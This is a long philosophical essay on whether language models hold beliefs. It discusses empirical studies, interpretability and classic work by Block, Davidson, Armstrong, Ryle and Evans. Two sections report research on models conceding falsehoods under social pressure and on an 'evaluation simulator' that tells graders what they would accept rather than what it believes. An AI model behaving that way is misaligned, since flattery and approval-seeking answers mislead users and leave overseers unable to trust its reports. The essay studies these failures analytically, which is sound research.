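In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder tested whether a model's answers to many different prompts are consistent enough to be predicted from a single number representing how strongly it believes something. They started from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's definition, by which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

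They used 500 cases of each of three kinds:

- A patient from a US health survey may have chronic kidney disease.
- A player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, may be a werewolf.
- A social science experiment compared two conditions, and the first may have produced the higher average result.

Each model answered sixteen prompts about each case. For the patients, one prompt asked for the probability of kidney disease as a number, two asked the model to choose from five graded answers, and thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision. Of those thirteen, one asked only whether to screen the patient, and four told the model to screen if the probability was at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent. Another four offered a bet, and the last four stated how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

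The bets and costs matched the stated probabilities. For example, a bet that wins nine points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if the probability of illness is above 10 per cent. A model with one settled opinion about the patient should therefore accept this bet if it would screen the patient at the 10 per cent threshold.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which is the model's degree of belief. The probabilities that the model states are scattered around z. For each yes-or-no prompt, the chance of a "yes" rises with z according to the formula

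logit(chance of yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The numbers α and β belong to the prompt, and β has to be positive. Together they fix a tipping point, the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Suppose, to use invented figures, that β is 3 and the tipping point is 10 per cent. The model would then say yes less than one time in a hundred if z were 2 per cent, about 65 times if z were 12 per cent and about 98 times if z were 30 per cent.

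These restrictions have the same purpose as Davidson's principle of charity. If z could relate to the answers in any way, one number could encode any behaviour, so a good fit would not be evidence about the model's beliefs.

For each model and each kind of case, Smolin and Wilder estimated the α and β of every prompt from one set of cases and tested them on others. For each new patient, they inferred z from the model's three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They tested nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra).

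For highly capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, as it probably would have if the models' decisions and probability estimates had come from separate opinions.

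The predictions also worked for kinds of prompt that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. For example, they could fit it to thresholds and costs and then predict bets, or fit it to two kinds of case and predict the third. The ordering score stayed close to 1 for the most capable models. For the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success of using all the other answers.

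Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. This could be caution about betting, which people show too, so it doesn't prove that the models had no opinion. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models do have degrees of belief but don't reliably turn them into probabilities and decisions.

In a further experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about the same case five times and gave five probability estimates after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates depended on which round of reasoning they followed. So a model sometimes forms its opinion partly as it reasons, and it may reach a different opinion in another conversation. This supports Chalmers's view that quasi-beliefs belong to the conversation thread, at least for questions that need working out.

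These are good results for an interpretivist, but they concern judgements about evidence in the prompt, so they show little about stored knowledge such as the capital of France. A simple kidney-risk calculator with a rule for each prompt would also do very well on the kidney cases. Dennett could accept that the calculator has very limited beliefs. An interpretivist who finds this absurd can require a broader range of abilities, since the calculator could not play Werewolf, but then has to say how broad the range must be.

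### Talking a model out of Madrid

Nobody argued with the answers to the sixteen separate prompts, but Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) did argue with models' answers in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* They call a belief core if many other beliefs depend on it. For example, someone who gave up the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 would have to give up most of what they thought about counting and measurement. According to the psychologists and philosophers they cite, people protect such beliefs even from arguments they cannot answer. Someone who can't find the mistake in Zeno's argument that motion is impossible still believes that things move.

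The researchers chose five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each conversation began with the falsehood, which the model rejected. The researchers then put pressure on it in four ways, without offering any evidence about the subject itself:

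- They told the model that it knew nothing and only repeated its training data.
- They asked it to trust them as a friend or partner.
- They used its earlier concessions against it.
- They criticised its way of arguing instead of answering its arguments.

A model counted as capitulating if it asserted the falsehood or openly withheld judgement, but not if it admitted it was not certain while still affirming the truth.

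Sokol and colleagues found a way to make every model give in. The older models typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after the researchers told them that friends must trust each other. Some of the newer models resisted these appeals but gave in to arguments about their training. They first conceded that their confidence only reflected their data, then applied that concession to the fact in question. None of them responded at that point by keeping the belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument.

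The study shows that this can happen, but not how often. Each model had five runs per falsehood and was counted as capitulating if it did so in at least one. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether conversations stopped once a model capitulated or all continued for twenty turns. The researchers didn't test people or less central beliefs under the same pressure, so models might give way less readily on Madrid's status than on some trivial fact, and people might give way too. All sixteen models are older than the GPT-5.6 models in Smolin and Wilder's study.

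Even if the models have no core beliefs, they may have ordinary beliefs, which people do give up in conversation. A model that comes to say that Barcelona is the capital of Spain may have changed its mind, or it may be playing along. Since the models started every new conversation by rejecting the falsehood, any change of mind lasted one conversation at most. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it explained that ships do not dip below the horizon but recede into the distance. This looks like drawing conclusions from a belief, but a storyteller would do the same. In the Barcelona example, it would be more revealing to ask the model, later in the same conversation, where to send an urgent letter to the Spanish government.

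### Looking inside still requires watching behaviour

A defender of the ground claim might prefer to look inside the network as the model gives way. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this cannot settle the matter alone. They mainly discuss probes, programs like the one that detected from a network's activity whether a subject was singular or plural. The probes they discuss are trained on sentences labelled true or false. If a probe can then sort new sentences correctly, researchers may infer that the network represents which sentences are true. Philosophers disagree about what else such a state would need to be a belief.

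Friedman and Duede object that other states could produce the same result. One is acceptance, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating something as true when acting, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept throughout a trial that her client is honest without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does and has to be fairly consistent, much like a belief, so a probe might not distinguish the two. People tell them apart by changing the circumstances, because belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. If the barrister wouldn't lend her client money, she probably doesn't believe he is honest.

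Nearly every sentence labelled "true" in a typical probing dataset is also one that experts widely believe, so a probe that succeeds on these sentences may be detecting either truth or wide belief among experts.

Friedman and Duede borrow a parallel from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field, which they adjust when another fish's field interferes. Researchers studied this response by applying electrical signals to the fish's whole body. When they watched the fish hunting, they realised that such signals came mainly from other fish, whereas prey produced narrow, local ones. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

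Friedman and Duede recommend severe testing, meaning tests that a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability or state in question. They describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for opinions, for example on banning single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, the researchers repeated the question and the choice. The models' stated opinions had shifted, and their choices had changed to match. If only the opinions had shifted, it would have been more plausible that the models were playing along. The letter to the Spanish government would test the Barcelona case in the same way.

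Friedman and Duede's argument convincingly explains how researchers find out what an inner state does. It does not show that behaviour is enough for belief, and a defender of the ground claim can accept it. Doctors needed to observe symptoms to discover which bacterium causes cholera, but someone can carry the bacterium without symptoms. Similarly, once researchers had used behaviour to identify which inner state was the belief, they might find that state in a model that was hiding the belief. Friedman and Duede mostly set aside the question of whether models have beliefs, and they warn that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another.

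### The weather reporter and its graders

That warning is most serious when a model knows more than the people testing it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and their co-authors describe an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. These measurements are "observable" for the AI, meaning it has direct access to them when it answers. Sunshine is "latent", or hidden from the AI, because the AI receives no measurement of it. But sunshine affects the temperature, so the AI may be able to work out whether the sun was shining.

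The developers can't see whether it's sunny either. They can check answers about the temperature against the report and reward the correct ones. For sunshine, they can only reward the answer they think is right, and the AI may be better than they are at working out whether it's sunny.

The developers want the AI to be honest, which is different from being truthful. A truthful answer is correct. An honest answer gives whatever the AI itself considers most likely, so that y is honest if

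Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every alternative ŷ

where Y is the hidden fact and the probabilities are the AI's own. For example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 times in 100. If he believes them on the hundredth occasion, his call is honest but wrong.

Rewarding the truth seems a sensible way to train for honesty. A referee who earns a bonus for each correct call does best by making the call he thinks is most likely to be right. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with enough ability and information is honest exactly when it is truthful.

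However, the AI might learn to give the answer that its graders would accept. The paper calls such an AI an evaluation simulator, and illustrates the danger with an AI trained to judge whether computer code is correct. Human engineers label every training example correctly, but would miss subtler errors in other code. The AI may learn to predict either which code is correct or which code the engineers would call correct, and its answers in training would be the same either way.

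Similarly, suppose that in the weather example the graders look only at rainfall and assume that dry days are sunny. This happens to be right at every weather station used in training. Later the AI receives reports from a coast where most dry days are sunny, but cold, still ones are foggy.

| | Dry day at a training station | Cold, still, dry day on the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | Sunny | Foggy |
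| Graders' verdict | Sunny | Sunny |
| Honest agent's answer | "Sunny" | "Foggy" |
| Evaluation simulator's answer | "Sunny" | "Sunny" |

### Why perfect feedback does not guarantee honesty

Friedl and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They call a training strategy indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that does as well as possible in the training conditions. Suppose the graders make no mistakes in those conditions but would make some elsewhere. The theorem states that an indifferent strategy may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

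1. Compare two goals. The truth goal awards a point for naming the most likely weather, and the approval goal awards a point for matching the graders' verdict.
2. The graders are always right in training, so both goals reward exactly the same answers there.
3. Imagine an agent that pursues the approval goal everywhere. In training, it also gets full marks by the truth goal.
4. An indifferent strategy could therefore produce this agent.
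5. On the coast the graders are wrong, so the agent says "sunny" even though the temperature and wind tell it that the day is foggy.

More training examples would help only if they included a case in which the graders' verdict was wrong, labelled with the correct answer. But the graders would not supply that label, because they get these cases wrong. A companion theorem covers graders who make predictable mistakes *during* training. Every agent that earns the maximum reward is then an evaluation simulator, because it earns more by reproducing the mistakes than by correcting them.

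The main theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. A real training method might favour honest agents, perhaps because reporting the weather is simpler than also modelling the graders, or it might favour simulators. The proof depends on the assumption of indifference, so developers could avoid its conclusion if they had a reliable way to prefer one agent over the other. Friedl and colleagues suggest using information from inside the network to give feedback. Their framework also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which makes honesty easier to define than it might be in practice.

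### Finite tests and complete behaviour

The theorem is compatible with the behaviour claim, which is about an agent's complete counterfactual behaviour. Two agents that believe the day is foggy can say different things and still look the same to their developers, but they look the same only in training. The paper defines an agent as a function that assigns a way of answering to every possible set of circumstances, including those that never arise. The honest agent and the simulator are different functions because they would answer differently on the coast, so someone who knew the complete counterfactual behaviour of both could tell them apart.

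The theorem counts against treating good results on a finite set of tests as proof of what a model believes. A simulator could do very well on Smolin and Wilder's sixteen prompts. If its graders were consistent, one number would predict all its answers, but that number would measure how strongly the simulator expected the graders to say the patient was ill.

Interpretivists have a harder time explaining how the simulator's behaviour could show that it believes the coast is foggy when it says "sunny". A less able but honest agent that considered only rainfall would also say "sunny". To distinguish the two, someone could tell both that the graders have installed a sunshine recorder on the coast and will check every answer against it. The simulator would then say "foggy", because it would now expect that verdict from the graders, while the less able agent would still say "sunny". The interpretivist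 can therefore attribute the belief about fog to the simulator based on what it would do if the graders could see the truth.

This reply works only if the belief would show in the simulator's behaviour in some circumstance. If it never would, the simulator is like the model too secretive ever to reveal what it had learned about France, and an interpretivist has to conclude that the simulator has no belief about fog. A defender of the ground claim could still say that it has one. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, because its proof requires at least one circumstance in which the two agents answer differently.

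## A lookup table that gives all the right answers

Testing the behaviour claim directly requires two systems that would give the same answers in every circumstance and differ only in how they produce them. The honest weather reporter and the evaluation simulator don't meet this condition because they would answer differently on the coast. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses as sensibly as a person, whatever anyone types to it, by looking up every reply in a list. Block concluded that the machine doesn't think.

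Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason rather than being clever. A machine with no thoughts has no beliefs either, so if he is right, a machine could say that Paris is the capital of France however the question was worded and still not believe it.

### The definition Block wanted to refute

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block argued against the idea that being intelligent just means being able to pass this test, but he first improved the idea.

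One problem was that a judge might reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply in purely behavioural terms. This was a large concession to his opponents, because he doubted that anyone could.

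Another problem was that intelligent people don't always act intelligently. They may be paralysed or playing dumb. Block dealt with this by requiring only the capacity to reply sensibly. Under the finished definition, a system is intelligent if and only if it has the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks.

The usual counterexamples don't easily refute this definition. Putnam's super-super-spartans feel pain without showing it, and a perfect actor could behave as if in pain while feeling none. It is harder to imagine someone faking intelligence perfectly, because keeping up an intelligent conversation on any subject seems to take intelligence. Block's machine is meant to keep up such a conversation without being intelligent.

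### How the machine works

A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a very large team of programmers who list all the conversations in which the second speaker's replies are always sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers write them as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They then record the list on tape.

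Suppose the judge begins by asking for the capital of France. The machine finds every conversation on the tape that starts with exactly that question, picks one at random and types its second sentence, which might be "Paris, dear." If the judge then asks whether she has ever been there, the machine keeps only the conversations that start with those three sentences, picks one at random and types its fourth. It repeats this process until the hour is up. The machine never contradicts itself foolishly within a conversation, because the programmers approved each conversation as a whole.

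In a second version, the programmers write just one reply to each possible opening remark, one reply to each remark that could follow, and so on. The conversations form a branching tree, which takes up much less tape because it stores the beginning that several conversations share only once. This version always gives the same answer to the same series of remarks.

Block thought that programmers could in principle do the same for a robot with eyes and limbs. If the robot's eyes supplied pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots, it could receive only finitely many series of pictures in a given time. The programmers could then list a suitable movement for each series.

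The machine has the capacity the definition requires, but Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the kind of information processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

He compared the machine to a man named Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Anyone who learns this stops treating his moves as evidence of skill at chess, although the moves are as good as before.

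Block's psychologism leaves room for many kinds of processing that can produce intelligence, though it may seem prejudiced against minds unlike our own. He claimed only that at least one kind cannot. He agreed that if Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be absurd to call them unintelligent because they reason differently from us.

### Davidson on acting because of a reason

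Block's argument depends on how people react to one strange machine, but Donald Davidson had already argued from ordinary human action that beliefs cause behaviour, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

Davidson asked what makes something the reason for which a person acted. On his account, a reason combines a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind with a belief that this act is of that kind. For example, a man wants to lose weight, believes that exercise will help, and exercises. All of this could be true even if he exercises only to please his doctor. The argument can be set out like this:

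1. Someone can have a reason for an act, and perform the act, without performing it for that reason.
2. So when a reason does explain an act, the person must have acted *because* of the reason.
3. The only satisfactory account of this "because" is that the reason caused the act.
4. Therefore, when a reason explains an act, the belief that forms part of the reason helped to cause the act.

Davidson's opponents rejected the third premise. Some of them thought a reason explains an act by showing what pattern it belongs to. If a driver approaching a turn raises his arm, for example, we understand what he is doing once we see it as signalling. Davidson replied that the driver might know he ought to signal but raise his arm for another reason, perhaps to wave to a friend. The pattern would be there, but it wouldn't explain why he raised his arm.

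A defender of the behaviour claim could try to explain the "because" by what the man would have done otherwise. On this account, he exercises because he wants to lose weight if he would have stayed at home without that wish. This is often a good test, but it fails when either of his two reasons would have been enough on its own. He would then have exercised without the wish to lose weight, even if that wish is what actually made him exercise.

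*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* offers a different reply. Those who agree with Davidson must explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another by saying that some reasons move people more strongly than others. Their opponents can say this too, so the dispute depends on which side better explains what this strength is. Even so, Davidson's paper convinced most philosophers. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of his contemporaries were sure that reasons could not be causes, but philosophers now often think it obvious that they are.

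Davidson's argument suggests one problem with Block's machine. Suppose someone asks the machine where to stay while visiting the French ministries, and it recommends a hotel in Paris. A programmer wrote that reply because she believed the ministries were in Paris. Her belief explains why the reply is on the tape, and the machine types it because it is on the tape. This explanation doesn't require the machine to believe anything.

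But the argument applies only to things that act for reasons, and whether machines do is part of the dispute. It also shows little about what a belief must be like internally. Davidson thought the laws connecting reasons with actions might turn out to be neurological, chemical or physical, without any reference to beliefs.

### Armstrong on what makes a disposition real

As Mellor (2015) explains in *Truthmaking vs Physicalism*, David Armstrong agreed with Ryle that beliefs are dispositions. But Armstrong disagreed about what follows from this, and gave his reasons in a discussion of dispositions in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968).

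Imagine two drinking glasses that sit in a cupboard until the day someone melts them down. One is fragile and the other is toughened. Nobody ever drops either of them, so neither ever breaks. Armstrong's reasoning can be applied to them as follows:

1. The first glass would have broken if someone had dropped it, and the second would not.
2. Something actual must make this true.
3. It can't be anything the glasses did, because they did the same things.
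4. So it must be a state of each glass, such as the way its atoms are bonded, which would have been responsible for what happened if someone had dropped it.
5. If beliefs are dispositions, a believer must also be in some actual state that is responsible for what they do, or would be responsible for what they would do.

*Dispositions, states and causes* sets out two further claims of Armstrong's. The first is that someone could in principle describe the underlying state without dispositional terms, as a chemist can describe a glass without calling it fragile. The second is that the disposition is identical to this state. Philosophers still disagree about both claims, but the conclusion about belief needs neither. Electric charge is a common objection to the first, since an electron is disposed to repel other electrons and physicists know of no further structure in it that explains this. The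 objection matters much less for brains and computers, which have plenty of internal structure.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle and Armstrong both thought that anything with a disposition must satisfy some conditional, such as "it would break if dropped". They disagreed about whether something else must make the conditional true. Armstrong complained that Ryle had left dispositions with nothing to support them.

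### Ryle's answer

Ryle would have said that Armstrong was looking for the wrong sort of thing. When a clown trips on purpose, the audience admires his skill, though a clumsy man might trip in exactly the same way. Ryle thought the clown's skill was a disposition, which is not an event of any kind. He therefore thought it was a mistake to conclude that the skill must be a hidden event inside the clown that causes the fall. As Alston explains in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, Ryle took a purely dispositional statement to be like a law, which people can use to predict what will happen, rather than a report of something that happened.

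This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that every clever act has a secret mental act behind it. But Armstrong's underlying state could be a lasting feature of the clown's brain, just as the bonding of the atoms is a lasting feature of the glass. It need not be a mental act or any other event.

Davidson agreed with Ryle that citing a disposition can explain something. Saying that sugar dissolved because it was soluble is slightly informative, since not everything dissolves in water. Describing its crystal structure is much more informative. Ryle said that a man who boasts from vanity does whatever he thinks will win people's admiration whenever he gets the chance. Davidson pointed out that this account already mentions what the man wants and what he thinks, which Davidson regarded as causes.

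Block's machine is a more serious problem for Ryle, who knew that a correct answer can be mindless. He described a parrot that squawks "Socrates is mortal" after someone has stated premises that imply it, and a boy who answers a multiplication problem by rote while thinking about cricket. Ryle distinguished both from people who are thinking by what else such people can do. A boy who can really multiply takes care, corrects his mistakes and can work out sums he has never seen. But the programmers have given Block's machine a sensible reply to every further question, and to anyone who sets it a new sum or points out a mistake. Ryle therefore has to accept that the machine thinks, or find some difference between it and a thinker other than what they would do.

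A more recent defender of Ryle has a better reason for refusing to name an inner cause. Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, accepts that beliefs explain behaviour causally, but denies that saying what someone believes picks out a particular state inside them, because he worries about what neuroscientists might find if it did. In one experiment, researchers studied a man whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a snowy scene to the right half and a chicken's claw to the left half. When they asked him to choose a related picture, his left hand, which the right half controls, pointed to a shovel. The left half of his brain, which controls speech, had not seen the snow, and he explained his choice by saying that people use shovels to clean out chicken coops.

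His choice and his explanation came from different states. If something similar often happens in people with undamaged brains, and if a belief has to be one state that produces both what people say and what they do, people may have far fewer beliefs than they suppose, or even none. Owens thinks a theory of belief should not carry this risk.

This is a good reason not to insist that each belief is a single, separate state. But it doesn't count against the more modest version of the ground claim, on which the states that produce the behaviour may be scattered around the system and may differ from one occasion to the next. Owens accepts that explanations in terms of belief are causal, so he can hardly deny that something causes the behaviour.

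### Would any ground do?

A defender of the behaviour claim can accept everything Davidson and Armstrong showed and still say that Block's machine has beliefs. The machine's tape and search mechanism are an actual state that causes every reply the machine gives and makes it true that it would have given other replies to other questions. So the machine has a present causal ground for its behaviour. On this view, a believer needs a ground of some kind, but no particular kind, just as a chair must be made of something but can be made of wood or plastic.

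Schwitzgebel's belief* works this way. As long as the programmers made Aunt Bertha consistent from one conversation to the next, the machine would believe* that Paris is the capital of France. If anything kept it from full belief, it would be a lack of experiences, not the tape.

So the claim that the ground must be of the right kind rests on Block's argument alone. Block said that the machine's processing lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires, which he thought might have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He admitted that he couldn't say much more, but he didn't think he needed to, because a definition of life that implied that paper clips are alive would be wrong even if nobody had a better one. That is true, but the comparison helps only if people find it just as obvious that the machine doesn't think.

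Block reports that Dennett responded by adding a condition to the definition: a system must reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. This excludes the tape machine. But as Block pointed out, the condition is about inner processing, so anyone who accepts it has given up the view that behaviour is enough. He also thought the condition was unclear. If it means that the search must never grow exponentially, people might fail it, since our brains may only delay this growth long enough to get through ordinary life. If delaying it is enough, some version of the machine might pass.

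Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine is unintelligent but thinks the reason is its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos a woman with poetry that someone else is whispering to him. This comparison seems to support Block, because the woman hears the same words whether the man makes them up or repeats them. She doesn't know where they come from, which is a fact about how the behaviour is produced.

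One can still say that the tape machine thinks. Nobody can refute this by pointing to a mistake, because the machine would make none. But anyone who says it must accept that a list of other people's sentences, with a device for searching it, has an opinion on every subject those people covered.

### Who did the thinking?

One explanation of what is wrong with the machine is that its programmers did all the thinking. One could object that this is true of every machine people build, but Block answered that it depends on what the builders put in. If they gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, it could come up with things that had never occurred to them. Its intelligence would then be its own, as a child's is even though the child's parents brought it about. But if the tape machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that exact pun and put it on the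 tape for that point in the conversation.

In a footnote, Block denied that the machine's past is what makes it unintelligent. The programmers only explain why such a stupid machine seems clever. If no programmers had ever existed, and the same machine, with the same tape, had come into being through a cosmic accident, nobody would have thought of the pun, so the machine would not be repeating anyone's joke. Block said it would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only search a list.

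Block's case is therefore about present processing, and it neither supports nor refutes the history claim. He argued that one kind of processing is not enough for thought, whatever its past, which leaves open whether the right kind is enough without the right past. The version of Model B that looks up its replies is a machine of Block's type, so his argument implies that it has no beliefs. But someone could accept his argument and still deny beliefs to the version that a hardware fault made identical to Model A, even though it has the same processing as Model A.

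### Why no real model is a complete table

The machine could never exist, at least with anything like the materials we have. Block gave a rough estimate of its size. There are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and he assumed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

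Block replied that this doesn't matter to his argument. His opponents were offering a definition of intelligence, and a definition is wrong if a system could conceivably meet it without being intelligent. This is a good reply to anyone who says that thinking *is* the capacity to converse sensibly. But the tape machine is no objection to the weaker claim that, given the laws of physics, nothing could converse so well without thinking. If that claim is true, behaviour is a very reliable sign of thought, though thought itself may still be something else.

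A real language model has a fixed set of tokens and accepts prompts only up to a certain length, so the number of prompts it could ever receive is finite. In principle, then, a lookup table could match any language model's response to every prompt. To allow for randomness in the model's answers, the table could list the probability of each possible answer.

The size of such a table is easy to work out. Suppose there are 50,000 possible tokens and every prompt is 100 tokens long, which is about a paragraph of English. There are 50,000 choices for each of the 100 places, so the number of prompts is

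50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Sixteen bits are just enough to specify one token out of 50,000. If a model had a trillion (10¹²) 16-bit weights, and each did nothing but record the first token of the reply to one prompt, the model could cover a trillion prompts. That would be enough for all 2.5 billion two-token prompts, but not for all 125 trillion three-token prompts.

Most strings of a hundred tokens are gibberish, and a table could leave them out. But even if only one string in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, the table would still need 10⁷⁰ entries. So if a model of this size responds sensibly to paragraphs nobody has written before, it can't be looking each one up in a complete list. It must work out at least some of its replies from parts or features that many prompts share.

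Showing that a system isn't a complete lookup table doesn't show that it has the richness Block was looking for, or which inner structure a believer needs. A simple program that adds any two fifty-digit numbers gives the right answer to about 10¹⁰⁰ different sums. No computer could store a list of them all, so the program uses a short rule instead, but few people would say that it thinks.

The calculation also doesn't show that a model never looks anything up. There are about 200 countries. If people asked for the capital of each in a thousand wordings in each of a hundred languages, that would make 20 million questions, and a trillion weights could hold a one-token answer to each of them 50,000 times over. Block suggested that a mixture of stored conversations and tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well in a Turing test as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation.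 A language model could also combine memorised answers to common questions with something else for the rest, and researchers have to examine actual models to find out how much each contributes.

Questions like "What is the capital of France?" are the easiest for a model to answer from a stored list. A request for a two-day itinerary for a lobbyist visiting four French ministries is different, because the dates, the ministries and the lobbyist's other needs can vary in too many ways for anyone to list every combination. A model that reliably books the hotel in Paris, whatever the other details, must be doing more than finding the whole request in a table, though it may still have looked up the word "Paris".

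## Two speakers of a hundred-sentence language

The program that adds fifty-digit numbers shows that a believer needs more than a way of avoiding a complete list, but Block left unclear what else it needs. Gareth Evans gave a simpler example in his 1981 paper *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, where two people understand exactly the same sentences because of different internal states. Wright examines this example closely in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986).

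Evans's language has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are a hundred sentences. If *a* names John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald. Suppose Anna memorised the language from a phrase book with a hundred entries and never noticed that the same names kept turning up, while Ben learned what each name refers to, what each predicate means and how to combine them. Anna and Ben would give the same correct answer if asked what any of the sentences means.

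Two theories fit these answers equally well. One has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. The other has twenty-one: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and a rule that a sentence is true if and only if the predicate applies to the thing named. Both imply the same hundred meanings, so the answers alone give no reason to say that the first describes Anna and the second Ben.

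Evans thought there was a real difference, because he understood dispositions in what he called a "full-blooded" sense, on which, as for Armstrong, a disposition involves an underlying state that causes the behaviour. On this view Anna has a hundred such states. Ben has twenty, one for each name and predicate. Two of these states together produce his response to any sentence, and each state helps produce his responses to ten sentences. The rule for combining words has no separate state, because Evans builds it into his definition of the others. For example, Ben has the state for *a* if, whenever he hears *a* joined to a predicate he understands, he judges that the sentence is true if and only if the predicate applies to John.

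### How to tell Anna from Ben

Evans proposed looking at how people acquire their understanding and how they lose it. Ten well-chosen sentences can include every name and every predicate once. After learning those ten, someone like Ben could understand the other ninety without having heard them, while someone like Anna would still have ninety to learn. If an illness destroyed Ben's state for *a*, he would stop understanding all ten sentences that contain that name, whereas Anna would lose only one sentence if she lost one of her states.

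A third test is to change what a word means. *Fa* used to mean that John is bald, and *Ga* that John is happy. If Ben learns that *Fa* now means that Mary is bald, he is likely to take *Ga* to mean that Mary is happy. Anna will correct her entry for *Fa* and leave the other nine sentences containing *a* as they were, unless she stops to think and notices the pattern.

None of these tests is conclusive by itself. Ben might have learned the parts first and then practised every sentence until he no longer needed them, in which case he would now be like Anna despite his different past. An injury might destroy ten of Anna's states at once if they lay next to each other in her brain. Evans thought that a full account of the brain would settle the matter. Wright disagreed, because scientists would need the evidence about learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept. Researchers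 who study language models have the problem Wright describes. They can read every number in the network, but nothing marks which of them make up a single state.

Wright's main objection was that Evans's claim doesn't support the theory with twenty-one axioms, because someone could keep the list of a hundred meanings and add that a single state in Ben's brain helps to explain his response to every sentence containing *a*. This is a serious objection to Evans's account of what a theory of meaning should look like. But it doesn't remove the difference between Anna and Ben, since the added claim is true of him and false of her.

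### What conversation cannot reveal

Anna and Ben would respond differently if somebody changed the meaning of a word. A defender of the view that behaviour is enough for belief can count this as a difference in their counterfactual behaviour, so Anna and Ben are not yet a counterexample to that view.

Block's machine is harder to distinguish from Ben. Its programmers have prepared a sensible reply to every remark, including "From now on, *a* refers to Mary," so it would pass the test of revision in conversation as well as he does. But erasing a reply from the tape would affect only the conversations that use it, whereas damaging Ben's state for *a* would affect ten sentences. Tampering with the two systems would reveal a difference that conversation does not.

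People don't normally count what a thing would do after tampering among its dispositions. A thick steel plate is not fragile just because it would shatter if someone replaced the steel with glass. A defender of the behaviour claim could still try to include what a system would do after tampering, but this is evidence about how the system produced its behaviour beforehand, which is what the ground claim is about.

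### One cause behind many performances

Martin Davies generalised Evans's idea in 1990. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) illustrates Davies's condition with an imaginary network that answers either "Paris" or "Berlin" to questions about where tourist attractions are. Many of the questions are about the Eiffel Tower but are worded differently. If the network has memorised the questions one by one, a separate process leads from each question to its answer. If instead a single mechanism helps to produce all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, Davies calls that mechanism a "causal common factor".

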